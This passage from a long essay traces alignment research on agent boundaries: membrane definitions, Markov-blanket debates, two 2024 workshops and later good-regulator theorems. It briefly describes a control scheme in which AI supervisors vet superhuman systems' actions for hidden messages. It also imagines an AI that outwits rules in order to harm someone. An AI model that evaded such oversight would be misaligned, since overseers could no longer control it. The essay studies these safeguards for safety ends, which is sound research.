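| Enclosing your house in concrete while you are inside | Probably | People can normally walk to the next street, and now you cannot |
| Giving you food you would have bought | Probably not | You can still refuse it |
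| Offering a bad trade after you happen to see an advertisement | Definitely not | It exploits a tendency that nobody corrupted |
| Showing you the advertisement | Maybe | It depends on whether the effect is within the normal range |

This improves on infiltration. Suppose M is a fixed description of how a healthy person works, and M⁺ is as accurate as possible. The gap is then the description error from Critch's October post, which equals infiltration plus the distance between M and the best rule that ignores the environment. A bullet that reaches the heart through the skin may add nothing to infiltration, but it greatly increases that distance, because no description of a healthy person predicts a stopped heart. However, somebody has to supply M and decide what counts as healthy or typical. Another problem, which Dalrymple himself mentioned, comes from the comparison with what would have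 happened anyway. If a person is already effectively imprisoned, pouring more concrete does not count as a further violation.

He called advertising a weak point of the concept, because the patterns people are already used to are "pretty bad". As a stopgap, he proposed preventing superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. Human-level AI supervisors would inspect each proposed action and reject any that carried a meaningful message.

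Other readers looked for harms that the definition would miss. One imagined Bob, who wants to hurt Steve and remembers him well. Bob has an AI system create minds that Steve would care about, tortures them, and never tells him. Nothing inside Steve's membrane changes. The commenter thought that adding rules against such cases would be worthless if the AI system wanted to hurt Steve and was cleverer than the people writing the rules. He concluded that it would be better to give the system a goal that didn't make it want to hurt Steve. Another reader doubted that any precise definition of a membrane could both be useful and come close to guaranteeing safety. He argued that there would be easy ways to destroy an agent without piercing a narrow membrane, but that if membranes included an agent's entire state, everyone would pierce everyone else's all the time. A third reader pointed out that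 he had offered no proof.

A simpler puzzle came from biology. Many viruses enter a cell without breaking through its membrane, because the cell lets them in much as it lets in nutrients. It is hard to explain why only the virus's entry is a violation without mentioning what is good for the cell. Critch's idea that a proper crossing leaves the cell's decision rule working would separate the two cases, but only by looking at what happens after the virus is inside.

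### Eisenstat's argument and the grasshopper

Dalrymple's definition starts from a model in which a person is already a distinct thing. He wrote that boundaries divide up an abstract causal model, not physical space. Others hoped to start from physics and find the person by looking for a Markov blanket. On 20 November 2023, Demski argued in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* that this was hopeless, and credited the argument to Sam Eisenstat.

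Demski had already tried it out on Lakin, using the example of a grasshopper. The example treats the world as a network of variables, each recording the physical state of one small patch of space at one moment. The grasshopper sits in the middle patch and a moment later will jump to the left or right patch, depending on, say, where a shadow falls. The task is to choose a set of variables as the blanket so that the inside contains the whole grasshopper and nothing else.

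No set works. If the inside includes both landing patches, it always includes some empty air. If it includes only the left patch, it contains air but not the grasshopper whenever the grasshopper jumps right. If it includes neither, the grasshopper leaves its own blanket as soon as it jumps. The method works for something that sits still or moves at a known speed in a known direction, but nearly everything one would call an agent moves in response to what it meets.

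Waiting to see which way the grasshopper goes does not help, because a Markov blanket is a property of the whole probability distribution, before anyone knows the values of the variables. Once you know all the values, no variable can tell you anything more about another, so every set of variables is trivially a blanket. One could instead build the network with a variable for "the grasshopper at this moment", wherever it is. But Demski wrote that you then already have something like a node labelled "you", and no longer need a blanket to find yourself.

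Wentworth replied that Demski was using too narrow a notion of a blanket. Demski's is "structural", a set of nodes that cuts the network in two. In general, a blanket can be any random variable that makes one chunk of the world independent of another, and it need not be a node. For the grasshopper, one such variable might be

S = the surface state in the left patch if the grasshopper is there, and in the right patch if it is there.

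S takes its value from different patches on different occasions, but it is still a function of the world's state. Variables like this can follow the grasshopper as it moves.

Wentworth had expected more resistance, so he raised an objection himself. He wrote that if we know which function of the world is the blanket, then presumably we already know where the agent is. He still thought agents' boundaries were basically Markov blankets, but he conceded that the simplest version leaves out something about where the agent is. This was supposed to rescue Demski's argument, but Demski did not accept the concession. He replied that he might know that skin temperature, lighting and so on together form a blanket without having any idea where the skin is.

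Demski at first marked the whole post "no longer endorsed". He later narrowed the retraction by adding to the title that boundaries are not Markov blankets "unless they're non-causal". Lakin removed a summary of the grasshopper argument from one of his own posts after three other alignment researchers told him that they did not understand the criticism and strongly disagreed with it.

Demski reported that Eisenstat was "somewhat satisfied" with Wentworth's answer but thought it raised further questions. A blanket built from the nodes of a causal network inherits the network's arrows, which distinguish inputs from outputs, but a blanket defined only by statistical independence has no arrows. Demski had mainly been criticizing Critch, who needs the arrows to tell perceptions from actions. Critch had described his own concept in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* as "an approximate directed (dynamic) Markov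 blanket". Wentworth's reply supports the "dynamic" part of that description but may undermine the "directed" part.

A commenter in the *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* discussion proposed getting the arrows back with a high-level causal model. Critch's condition on useful abstractions, that simplifying and predicting give the same result in either order, would have to hold under interventions too:

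Abstr(Tᵢ(w)) ≈ T′ⱼ(Abstr(w)),

where i is an intervention on the physical world and j is the matching intervention in the simplified one. "Warm the grasshopper's skin" would then match "warm the left patch" when the grasshopper is on the left and "warm the right patch" when it is on the right. This looks promising, but nobody in the discussion worked it out.

The commenter also observed that Critch's boundary was a function of the world's whole state from the start, so it could already depend on where the agent was. Demski guessed that this was equivalent to Wentworth's reply. I think that is right, which means that Eisenstat's argument refutes a method of searching for boundaries by testing each set of physical variables for independence, but not Critch's definition.

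The other problem is how to search instead. A world with ten yes-or-no variables has 1,024 sets of variables to test, but it has 2¹⁰²⁴ yes-or-no functions of those variables, a number with 309 digits. Most of these functions are meaningless, and some may screen off one odd part of the world from another without corresponding to anything alive. One reader wanted to treat position as another property of the grasshopper, like its hunger or temperature, so that jumping would not move its boundary. Someone asked how an AI system would find these properties in the first place. Garrabrant had made a similar complaint in 2022 about models that start with the world already divided into objects. Two years after Demski's post, Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, still knew of no program that used blankets to find agents in raw data.

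A defender of active inference objected that blankets never had to stay still, and said that the blankets of single nodes could be combined by taking the nodes they share. The reply was a counterexample, a three-by-three grid with arrows running right and down. The blankets of the two top corners share only the node between them, which does not separate the corners from the rest of the grid because arrows also lead down from each corner.

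### Which histories count?

In 2024 an alignment researcher posting as Dalcy planned to use machine learning to avoid the search problem. One neural network would learn to divide the state of a simulated world into Critch's four parts, and a second would learn to reverse the division so that no information was lost. Training would minimize estimated infiltration and exfiltration. Another network would then learn the system's decision rule.

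Dalcy planned to use a cellular automaton such as Lenia as the test bed. Chan (2018) describes Lenia as a continuous version of the familiar grid automata and identifies more than 400 "species" of pattern in it that resemble microscopic organisms. Some glide across the screen and recover from disturbances. Dalcy wanted to compare a world containing such a glider with one containing only random debris, to see whether infiltration was lower in the first. One could scramble the grid before showing it to the network to check that the network was not simply picking out compact blobs.

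Dalcy then withdrew the plan. Infiltration depends on φ, the distribution over histories, which somebody has to choose. If φ includes only histories in which a glider crosses an empty screen, so little happens that many arbitrary divisions will have low infiltration. A glider seems to have a boundary because it would stay in one piece if something hit it, so φ must also include histories with collisions. Somebody would still have to decide how many collisions to include and how hard they should be.

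The effect on the numbers can be severe. Let E be a harmful bit in the environment that is 1 once in every 1,000 steps on average, independently of everything else, and suppose that the person's viscera always copy it. Her boundary gives her no protection at all. Infiltration per step is the uncertainty in E:

H(0.001) = −0.001 log₂ 0.001 − 0.999 log₂ 0.999 ≈ 0.011 bits.

The figure is 0.011 at every step, about what a fair coin toss would give if it overwrote an otherwise random bit in the viscera on one step in eight. Yet over 1,000 steps the harm has a 63% chance of happening at least once. Reporting the maximum over time instead of the average makes no difference, because the figure is the same at every step.

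| Chance of harm per step | Infiltration per step | Score of a step on which the harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 bits | 10.0 bits |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00002 bits | 19.9 bits |

The last column shows the logarithm of how much more likely the person's next state was given the environment, which is the single-step score that would fit Dalrymple's hypothesis. This score registers the harm when it occurs, but it measures only surprise, so a rare, harmless event that got inside in the same way would score just as high.

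Intervening on E settles the matter more directly. When E is set to 1 and then to 0, the viscera follow every time, however rarely E would have been 1 if left alone. If a fair coin sets E, infiltration is one bit. Interventions also help with the stone that met Critch's definition of a living system. Dalcy's example was a rock that exactly fits a pipe and seems to have the goal of blocking it, but does not adapt when the pipe is widened. The Causal Incentives researchers take this approach, looking for agents by changing something and checking whether the system adapts. Dalcy suspected that the result would be two separate measures, one for information and one for causes.

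Using interventions still requires choosing a range of histories, because no membrane survives every intervention. A hot enough fire, for example, will get through any membrane. Dalcy suggested taking the range from the stable mechanisms in the world, such as a gun that fires in random directions or a shortage of food, and leaving out starting conditions so finely arranged that everything dissolves into noise. That seems sensible for gliders but leaves out too much for AI safety, since a very capable AI system could build mechanisms that have never existed and arrange conditions as finely as it liked. Dalrymple's design does better because its histories would come from running the system's own plan forward in a model of the world. They would therefore include any new machine in the plan, provided that the model could represent it.

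## The two workshops of 2024

On 27 November 2023, a week after Demski's post against Markov blankets, Lakin (2023) posted *Apply to the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop for AI Safety*, inviting people to Austin, Texas, to discuss boundaries in person. He still expected Markov blankets to supply the mathematics. Demski attended anyway, as did Critch, Garrabrant and Dalrymple, who had developed the idea of boundaries mostly in separate posts and in comments on each other's work.

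### Austin, February 2024

Lakin organised the workshop with Evan Miyazono, a physicist who had just founded Atlas Computing, a non-profit meant to carry forward Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture. Miyazono had spent six years at Protocol Labs, a company that builds decentralised internet software, where Dalrymple was on his team. Dalrymple, Garrabrant, Critch, Duettmann, Tushant Jha and Alex Zhu had already agreed to come. Lakin wanted four to six more people, with experience in computer security, active inference, embedded agency or the gap junctions between cells.

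He asked how boundaries could help with safety, which fields already had theories of them, and which empirical projects could test the approach soon. He also wanted a formal definition of a boundary protocol, and he hoped to replace physical time in Critch's definition with "logical time", which orders events by what depends on what. The application he described most concretely was protecting critical computer systems by giving the encryption key for each piece of memory only to processes that needed to read or change it. Engineers would choose these boundaries themselves, so the application, though useful, would not test whether anyone could find the boundary of a living thing.

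On Manifund, a website where people raise money for charitable projects, Lakin (2023) explained how he expected the meeting to lead to research. "Chefs" such as Dalrymple, Critch and Garrabrant, who had thought about boundaries for a long time, would choose directions, think up empirical projects and hand them to "cooks", who had time to take on something new. Lakin asked for about $40,000, enough to pay four cooks $10,000 each for a month. Raising the money beforehand would let them start straight after the workshop without waiting for a funder to decide.

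Thirteen people met from 10 to 12 February. Lakin names five besides the original eight: Demski; Manuel Baltieri, a researcher based in Japan; Jeff Beck, a neuroscientist who works on active inference; Lisa Thiergart, who had studied how to steer language models; and Adam Goldstein. Lakin refers readers to a personal retrospective by Miyazono for what they discussed.

Before the meeting, Miyazono guessed in a comment on Lakin's dialogue with Dalrymple that the participants might consider only how to preserve life, and might treat boundaries that depend on law or custom as out of scope. Dalrymple wanted to ask a more abstract question, whether to build the concept of a boundary into the basic terms an AI system uses to describe the world or to look for boundaries afterwards in a model that people had helped to make. Miyazono later said the purpose of the Austin workshop was to work out what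 one might want to do with boundaries at all. The organisers also learned from the workshop to set aside a long block of time for writing.

### From a seed fund to another workshop

Lakin's plan for the cooks changed before the chefs met. On 13 January he wrote that the people he had invited all seemed to have research funding anyway. He was now more interested in paying for a larger, five-day workshop in Berkeley in April, which Dalrymple had asked him to plan. He sought up to $93,392 for it, though he thought $75,000 more likely. The change made sense, because a month's pay is a weak reason for someone who already has a salary and a research agenda to put that agenda aside.

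Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and runs ACX Grants, awarded Lakin the $40,000. In his application, Lakin had promised to return the money if the Austin workshop produced no interesting projects. On 6 February, Lakin asked whether he could instead spend it on the Berkeley workshop if he did not pass it on to projects from Austin. According to the exchange Lakin posted, Alexander agreed on 8 February, two days before the Austin workshop began.

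The participants in Austin could still have proposed projects. On 28 February, Miyazono (2024), in *Atlas Computing updates*, still described the grant as money "for regranting", or passing on to others. But Lakin now had a use for it that did not depend on their proposals.

| Source of money | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| ACX Grants | about $29,900 | Berkeley workshop |
| ACX Grants | $3,000 | Thomas Cederborg's work on roughly acausal definitions of autonomy and boundaries (June 2024) |
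| ACX Grants | $3,000 | Baltieri's journey from Japan to ILIAD, a conference on the theory of AI alignment (July 2024) |
| ACX Grants | $4,100 | A project of Jha's that Lakin was not sure he could name (September 2024) |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $5,000 | Austin workshop, or seed funding if Lakin preferred |
| Austin Chen | $1,000 | Lakin's Manifund appeal for projects from the Austin workshop |
| Foresight Institute and Blake Borgeson | not stated | Austin workshop |

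The Berkeley figure is the $40,000 minus the three smaller grants, which Lakin made from leftover funds. It is well under half of what he had expected to need, so either the workshop cost much less than planned or somebody else paid the rest. Lakin offered to share a detailed spreadsheet on request.

The Long-Term Future Fund supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future. The $5,000 figure comes from Lakin. In the fund's report, *May 2023 to March 2024*, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) count 141 grants worth $5,363,105, an average of about $38,000. They describe six of these in detail, but the workshop is not among them. One of the six went to Thiergart and a colleague, who received $40,000, as much as Alexander's whole grant for boundaries, to turn finished research on steering language models into academic papers.

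Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, had heard Lakin lecture and found his way of thinking about agents novel but at a very early stage. He kept his donation small to avoid a conflict of interest, since the two were friends. A private donor Lakin did not name paid for Lakin's own research on boundaries.

### Berkeley, April 2024

Lakin announced the Mathematical Boundaries Workshop as a five-day event, and Miyazono initially gave its dates as Wednesday 10 April to Sunday 14 April. Afterwards, Miyazono described it as a four-day event that began on Thursday. Wednesday may have been for arrivals.

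Lakin, Miyazono and Baltieri wanted the participants to make enough mathematical decisions to end up with a usable model, so they invited people with more mathematical training than the group in Austin. About two-fifths of the participants worked in applied category theory, which describes how systems fit together by studying the maps between them. Another two-fifths came from artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in simulations and machines. The rest usually attended interdisciplinary conferences.

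Fewer people came to both workshops than the organisers had intended, because many were unavailable. Dalrymple, who had asked for the workshop, could not come. Miyazono then had to do much of the moderating, but he felt he did not know enough mathematics for it and was also due to speak at another Berkeley conference that weekend. Baltieri took over with Brendan Fong, who leads the Topos Institute, a research institute for applied category theory. They could judge the mathematics better, but Dalrymple was the person with a definite use for the result, and without him it was harder to say what a usable model would be for.

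On Thursday, the breakout groups met only after lunch because people wanted to keep discussing a talk by Martin Biehl. One group looked for a way to define a thing by the wholes it takes part in, instead of the usual way, by its parts. The other tried to describe gliders, the moving patterns of cellular automata, as systems in which each state has a list of possible successors. Because such a list needs no probabilities, it might avoid part of the difficulty that made Dalcy withdraw a plan to find gliders, though someone would still have to decide which successors count as possible.

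On Friday morning Nathaniel Virgo gave a talk on control theory, and the participants liked it so much that they agreed to spend the rest of the workshop on related ideas. His subject was the good regulator theorem, a 1970 result usually summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A thermostat is a very simple case. It has to be in one state when the room is too cold and in another when the room is warm enough, so its state reflects the room's. That afternoon one group worked on generalising a related principle, the law of requisite variety, according to which a regulator needs enough different responses to deal with the disturbances it meets.

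Control theorists usually take the line between a regulator and the thing it regulates as given, so turning to control theory did not help anyone find a boundary. But it was relevant to a weakness in Critch's definition, which is that a dead cell can still meet it if the membrane is unbroken. A dead cell no longer keeps its chemistry within the range that life requires, so a theory of regulation might offer a way to tell it from a living one.

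### Disagreement about the word "system"

The other Friday group went through Virgo's talk slowly and wrote down all his key words and symbols. According to Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024), an account by one of the participants, they soon found that they did not mean the same things by them. One item on their list was

h : E × A → E × A.

Virgo meant the formula in a simple sense. E and A are sets of states, E × A is the set of all pairs with one state from each, and h maps each pair to another. For example, if a room is either cold or warm and its heater is either on or off, there are four pairs, and h might give the pair that comes next. But one person in the group was translating the formula into polynomial functors and another into fibrations, two more abstract ways of describing how things vary and interact. Each translation came with its own assumptions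 about what a system is. The participants had come to argue about "boundary" and "boundary violation" but ended up negotiating the meanings of "system" and "dynamics".

The writer concluded that the organisers of any later workshop should settle the basic vocabulary in advance, and that participants should change it only if they could show that they had to. As a start, the group proposed definitions of "interface", "system" and "interaction" from the work of David Jaz Myers, a category theorist. Agreeing on vocabulary beforehand would have saved time, but these definitions suit people who want to reason about given boundaries better than people who want to discover them. One fixes an interface first and then defines a system as something that has it, and an interface in this sense is already much like a boundary.

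The group also listed ideas it had yet to define precisely, including "time" and "part of the system", both of which Critch's definition relies on. In November, Lakin had asked how to do without physical time, and in April the mathematicians were still looking for a shared definition of time.

They spent most of Saturday writing, as the organisers had planned after Austin, while a small group discussed systems whose next state is not fully determined. On Sunday some participants left, a few guests arrived, and the conversation covered a wide range of topics.

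### Membranes and viability regimes

Miyazono drew a distinction from the workshop between two kinds of boundary, which helps with several of the agenda's older puzzles. Physical boundaries, which he suggested calling "membranes", separate an agent's body from its surroundings, though they need not be literally made of matter. The other kind, which he suggested calling "margins" or "viability regimes", are ranges of conditions within which the agent does well. A person's skin is a membrane, and the range of body temperatures she can survive is a viability regime.

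People had often conflated the two in conversation. The account of the Friday group, for example, lists the walls of a home, the borders of a nation and the set-point of a thermostat as boundaries that let its writer relax. Walls and borders separate one region from another, but a set-point is a temperature, which has no inside.

With both terms available, one can describe cases that had caused trouble for a rule against crossing boundaries:

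| Case | Crosses the membrane? | Leaves the viability regime? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone stabs her | Yes | Yes, if the wound is serious |
| A surgeon removes her tumour | Yes | No, if the operation goes well |
| An AI system removes oxygen from the air | No | Yes |
| A friend talks to her | No | No |

The missing oxygen shows why Dalrymple thought a safety specification would need separate entries for clean air and water. These entries protect the viability regime, and even an exact description of the membrane would not include them. Surgery is a harder case, because a surgeon who operates against a patient's will may keep her well within the range in which she can live and still do her a grave wrong. The distinction therefore does not remove the need for a boundary protocol.

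Using viability regimes also has a drawback. Lakin and Critch liked boundaries partly because one could respect a living thing without knowing what was good for it. To specify a viability regime, someone has to decide which conditions are good enough, and Miyazono described this as separating an agent's happy states from its sad ones. A biologist could probably measure the range for a bacterium, but the range for a person depends on whether "viable" means alive, healthy or content, and contentment is close to a preference.

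### What became of the plans

After the workshop, Miyazono, Baltieri and Fong discussed holding another. They considered attaching it to a conference that most participants would attend anyway, but the category theorists and the artificial-life researchers mostly went to different conferences. Miyazono was unsure how much more organising he wanted to do, though he said he had felt the same before both workshops.

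He did propose a more specific problem, inspired by Dalrymple's hope of combining many scientific models. Biologists might describe a cell by its membranes and organelles, the working parts inside it, while chemists describe it by its molecules. Someone who specifies a boundary violation in the biologists' model should be able to identify the same violation in the chemists' model with confidence. Without a way to do this, a safety specification written for one model would be of little use when an AI system planned with another. Miyazono warned that work on this problem might result in something very different from Critch's division of the world into four parts.

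The empirical projects that Lakin had hoped for are hard to trace. His final report on the ACX grant named no project that the chefs designed in Austin and the cooks carried out. Cederborg's grant was for work on definitions, and Baltieri's was for travel. Jha's project may have been empirical, but Lakin did not describe it. Alexander's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025) reports only that the workshop "was completed successfully" and links to a write-up. It lists the grant under the Austin workshop's name, although about three-quarters of the money went to the Berkeley workshop.

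Atlas Computing and the Topos Institute continued to collaborate, but on other subjects. Miyazono reported in *Atlas Computing updates* (2024) that by July the two had published a report on AI tools for formal methods, the techniques engineers use to prove that software does what it should. They had also agreed to build prototypes, and Atlas had taken on someone to develop hardware for controlling AI chips. In his October *Q4 kickoff update* (2024), Miyazono wrote that the prototypes would begin with tools for writing and debugging software specifications. Neither update mentions a boundaries project or workshop.

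## Mathematical work after the workshops, 2024 to 2026

At Berkeley in April 2024, the participants wrote mostly about mathematics needed before defining a boundary: how systems fit together, how much a regulator can achieve, and how to handle systems whose next state is not fully determined. In 2025 three of them, Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and Manuel Baltieri, published theorems about regulation with the category theorist Matteo Capucci. Someone else made the main attempt to find agents in data.

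### The write-ups from Berkeley

The definitions of "interface", "system" and "interaction" in the Topos Institute post come from David Jaz Myers's double categorical systems theory. The theory covers joining systems into larger ones and comparing one system with another.

A thermostat's interface, for example, is a temperature reading coming in and an on/off signal going out. A room has an on/off signal and the weather coming in, and a temperature going out. An interaction is a wiring plan. It connects the thermostat's signal to the room's heater and the room's temperature to the thermostat's sensor, and it leaves the weather unconnected. Applying the plan to the two systems gives a third, a heated room whose only input is the weather. In general, if φ is a plan for joining interfaces s₁, …, sₙ into an interface t, and S₁, …, Sₙ are systems with those interfaces, then

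Sys(φ)(S₁, …, Sₙ)

is a system with interface t.

Comparing systems means mapping a detailed system to a simpler one, such as all the air molecules in a room to a single temperature. "Double" refers to the two operations, joining and comparing. The theory keeps them consistent, so joining simplified parts gives a simplification of the whole. Solving Evan Miyazono's problem of how to recognise the same boundary violation in a biologist's model and a chemist's would require something like this.

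The post does not define "boundary". Its writer still wanted to make several ideas precise, including a system's state space and the "forward-closed" parts of it, which are sets of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. For example, the temperatures between 19 and 25 °C are a region of a room's states, and this region is forward-closed only if a room that starts in that range always stays there.

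Biehl wrote up an attempt to generalise the law of requisite variety, which limits what a regulator can do with a given number of responses. Suppose the temperature outdoors can be any whole number from 0 to 8 °C, and a heater has three settings, which keep a room 14, 17 or 20 degrees warmer than outdoors. If the heater always uses the best setting, the room will be at 20, 21 or 22 °C. No policy can narrow this further. With three settings for nine outdoor temperatures, at least one setting has to serve three of them, and those three lead to three different room temperatures. More generally, if different disturbances always have different results under the same response, then

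number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses.

Better insulation would also narrow the range of room temperatures, since changes in the weather would affect the room less. A boundary and a regulator can therefore partly replace each other, which may be why people who had come to discuss boundaries adopted control theory so readily.

Saturday's small group on nondeterminism led to a post by a participant named Kevin. A deterministic system has one possible next state, a "possibilistic" system has a list of them, and a probabilistic system has a list with a probability for each. *Nondeterministic behaviours in double categorical systems theory* (Wang, 2025) later extended Myers's theory to nondeterministic systems. The extended theory can also represent imprecise probability, where one knows only that the right distribution is within some range. David Dalrymple's design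 for provably safe AI needs a world model that can do this, though Wang's paper is about systems in general and not boundaries.

### The good regulator theorem and its gap

Virgo's talk at Berkeley was about Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 good regulator theorem. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) restates the theorem as a claim about regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible. In this version, the simplest such regulator must be a homomorphic image of the system, meaning a copy in which some of the system's states may be merged. This is narrower than the slogan that every good regulator must be a model.

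Suppose a day is either cold or mild, and a heater can burn gas, run on electricity or stay off:

| | Gas | Electricity | Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold day | 20 °C | 20 °C | 10 °C |
| Mild day | 30 °C | 30 °C | 20 °C |

A heater that burns gas on cold days and stays off on mild days keeps the room at 20 °C. The weather determines the heater's state, and in this limited sense the heater is a model of the weather. But a heater that tosses a coin on cold days to choose between gas and electricity regulates the temperature equally well, and the weather no longer determines its state. Conant and Ashby excluded such regulators as unnecessarily complex.

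Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the original 1970 theorem shows only that some good regulators are models. John Wentworth and one other person had already made this point in blog posts. Artificial life researchers had also built many machines that did their jobs with no apparent model.

### The internal model principle

Control theorists have a related result, the internal model principle. If a controller can cancel a class of disturbances, under certain assumptions it must contain a model of whatever produces them. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues separated these assumptions and asked whether a "model" in this sense has anything to do with beliefs.

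A heater on a timer can illustrate their theorems. Suppose clear and cloudy nights alternate, and a room needs heating every night but never by day. The environment then passes through four states in a fixed order: a clear night, the day after it, a cloudy night and the day after that. The timer turns the heater on each night and off each day. If the timer gets out of step, the room becomes too hot or too cold, and a sensor resets the timer.

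For systems that run without inputs, Baltieri and colleagues define a model as a function μ from the states of one system to those of another. It must reach every state of the second system and satisfy

μ(next(x)) = next(μ(x)).

In the example, μ sends both kinds of night to "on" and both kinds of day to "off". Advancing the weather and then applying μ gives the same result as applying μ and then advancing the timer. Andrew Critch had used an approximate version of this condition in December 2022 to say when someone's simplified picture of the world is useful.

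The principle needs four assumptions:

| Assumption | In the example |
|---|---|
| The environment runs by itself, and reaches the controller only through the thing controlled | The heater does not affect the weather, and the timer senses only the room |
| From any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches the target states and stays there | The sensor gets the timer back into step |
| Once there, the controller runs without input | The timer then needs no sensor |
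| The environment's state then fixes everything else | On a clear night, the heater is on and the room is comfortable |

From the first three assumptions, Baltieri and colleagues prove that the settled controller models the whole settled system, including the controller itself. Adding the fourth gives the traditional result, that the controller models the environment. They find the fourth assumption hard to justify and the third very strong. An ordinary thermostat violates the third, because it must keep responding to the temperature to hold a room within a range.

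Their main theorem is that whenever one system without inputs models another through μ, an observer can interpret the first as carrying out Bayesian filtering, which means updating beliefs about something that changes over time. These beliefs are sets of possibilities, without probabilities. When the timer is in state m, the observer attributes to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states that μ sends to m. While the heater is on, the timer "believes" that it is night, either clear or cloudy, and at the next step it "believes" that it is day. The beliefs for different timer states never overlap, and no observation changes them, so the timer's belief about a night never narrows to clear or cloudy.

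The theorems assume that the world is already divided into environment, controlled object and controller, and none of them helps determine where the divisions should fall. Baltieri and colleagues do not use Critch's boundaries, and they acknowledge no workshop. Their acknowledged funders include the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the British agency where Dalrymple ran his programme. ARIA supported Capucci.

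### Regulators that can be read as having beliefs

In August 2025, Virgo and colleagues published a theorem that does not require most of these assumptions. An agent has internal states x, performs an action r(x), receives a sensor value s and moves to a new state u(x, s). The environment has states y and responds to each action with a new state and a sensor value. Everything is deterministic and happens in discrete steps.

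The observer chooses a "good set" G of pairs (x, y), the combinations of agent and environment that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty, forward-closed set R. Once the pair is in R, it can never leave, so success continues forever.

Virgo and colleagues mention a thermostat that should keep a room between 19 and 25 °C. To see the definition at work, suppose the room warms by one degree per step while the heater is on and cools by one degree while it is off. The sensor reports "low" at 20 °C or below, "high" at 24 °C or above, and "middle" in between. The thermostat switches on at "low", switches off at "high", and otherwise leaves the heater alone. One possible R is:

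| Heater | Temperatures in R | Temperatures after one step |
|---|---|---|
| On | 20, 21, 22, 23 | 21, 22, 23, 24 |
| Off | 21, 22, 23, 24 | 20, 21, 22, 23 |

If the heater is on at 23 °C, the room warms to 24 °C, the sensor reads "high" and the heater turns off. The resulting pair is in the second row of the table. Every other pair in the table also leads to a pair in the table.

The table can also be read as a list of beliefs. For each state of the agent, let

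ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }.

While the heater is on, the observer attributes to the thermostat the belief that the room is at 20, 21, 22 or 23 °C. A reasoner with that belief, who knew that the heater was on, would expect between 21 and 24 °C next. A report of "middle" would leave 21, 22 or 23, and a report of "high" would leave only 24. The thermostat's new belief must contain every temperature that such a reasoner would still consider possible:

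update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)).

It may contain more, because Virgo and colleagues allow agents to forget. After "high", it could be inferred that the room is at exactly 24 °C, but this thermostat keeps only the state "off", and the belief that goes with "off" covers everything from 21 to 24 °C.

They prove that R is forward-closed exactly when ψ updates consistently in this way, and their main theorem follows quickly. Let φ(x) be the set of y for which (x, y) is in G, which represents what the agent wants in state x. For a given G and R, an agent is a good regulator if and only if ψ(x) is non-empty for at least one state x and an observer can interpret the agent as having the beliefs ψ, updating them consistently, and always believing that what it wants is the case.

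The proof is short because R and ψ contain the same information in two forms. The theorem covers every good regulator in this setting, including agents that cannot see their whole environment. Virgo and colleagues say it is not obvious how to extend the theorem from certainties to probabilities.

An observer who picks a different R gets different beliefs. For the same thermostat, the largest possible R runs from 19 to 24 °C with the heater on and from 20 to 25 °C with it off, which makes the beliefs vaguer. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" that things are as they should be never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept that their theorem applies to doorstops and call the resulting model trivial. A detective's beliefs, at the other extreme, depend on every clue. They think the difference lies in how "intertwined" an agent is with its environment, but they have no measure of this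 yet.

Critch's definition of a living system had the same problem with a stone. The good set, G, helps with another problem in Critch's definition, a cell that has died inside an unbroken membrane. Virgo and colleagues suggest that one might formalise autopoiesis, the self-production of living things, by letting G contain all the states in which the system still exists, which would put a dead cell outside G. This would make Miyazono's "viability regime" precise, if someone could specify the states in which a system counts as existing. Virgo and colleagues' definition of a good regulator is also permissive, because a cell that survives from one starting state qualifies even if it would die from many others.

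Virgo and colleagues use the word "boundary" only in passing, once for Ashby's idea of an organism's viability boundary and once for a choice that the observer makes. The observer must decide which system to treat as an agent, where it ends, what it is trying to do, and how it does it. They doubt that any of these is an inherent property of the system. Critch had hoped for nearly the opposite, a division that different observers could find by measuring flows of information. Virgo and colleagues mention ways to reduce the observer's part, such as studying every possible division of a system into agent and environment, or scoring the divisions numerically. Infiltration, Critch's measure of leakage, could serve as one of the scores, but it has no place in their current model. There, the environment can affect the agent only through the sensor, so a gamma ray that damages a cell's DNA would have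 to count as something the cell perceived.

They credit no workshop and do not cite Critch. They say the research came partly from an effort to remove the approximations from Karl Friston's work. Virgo and Biehl had been developing this kind of interpretation since 2021. But there is some continuity with the Berkeley workshop, where the group that went through Virgo's talk listed forward-closed sets and a map from pairs of states to pairs of states. Both are central to the 2025 theorem. Virgo most likely brought these ideas with him to the workshop.

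*Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* applies the new theorem to observers in a world represented as a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join many points. Each observer senses only its boundary with the rest of the network, so this work also assumes the boundary from the start.

### Looking for agents in raw data

Zarncke, who runs a German non-profit for alignment research, published *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* on 22 December 2025. He wanted a program that could take unlabelled measurements from a simulated world and work out which variables belong to which agent. He lists Critch's sequence as related work, but his blanket condition comes from Kirchhoff, Friston and colleagues' 2018 paper. His program works as follows:

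1. Discard variables that hardly change.
2. Group the rest into N clusters, putting variables with high mutual information together.
3. Test whether each cluster has a Markov blanket, allowing a small leakage ε.
4. If the tests fail, reduce N and go back to step 2.
5. Sort each cluster's variables into sensory, active and internal ones, and count everything else as external.

With I for internal, S for sensory, A for active and E for external states, the test is whether

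P(I′, E′ | I, S, A) = P(I′ | I, S, A) · P(E′ | I, S, A).

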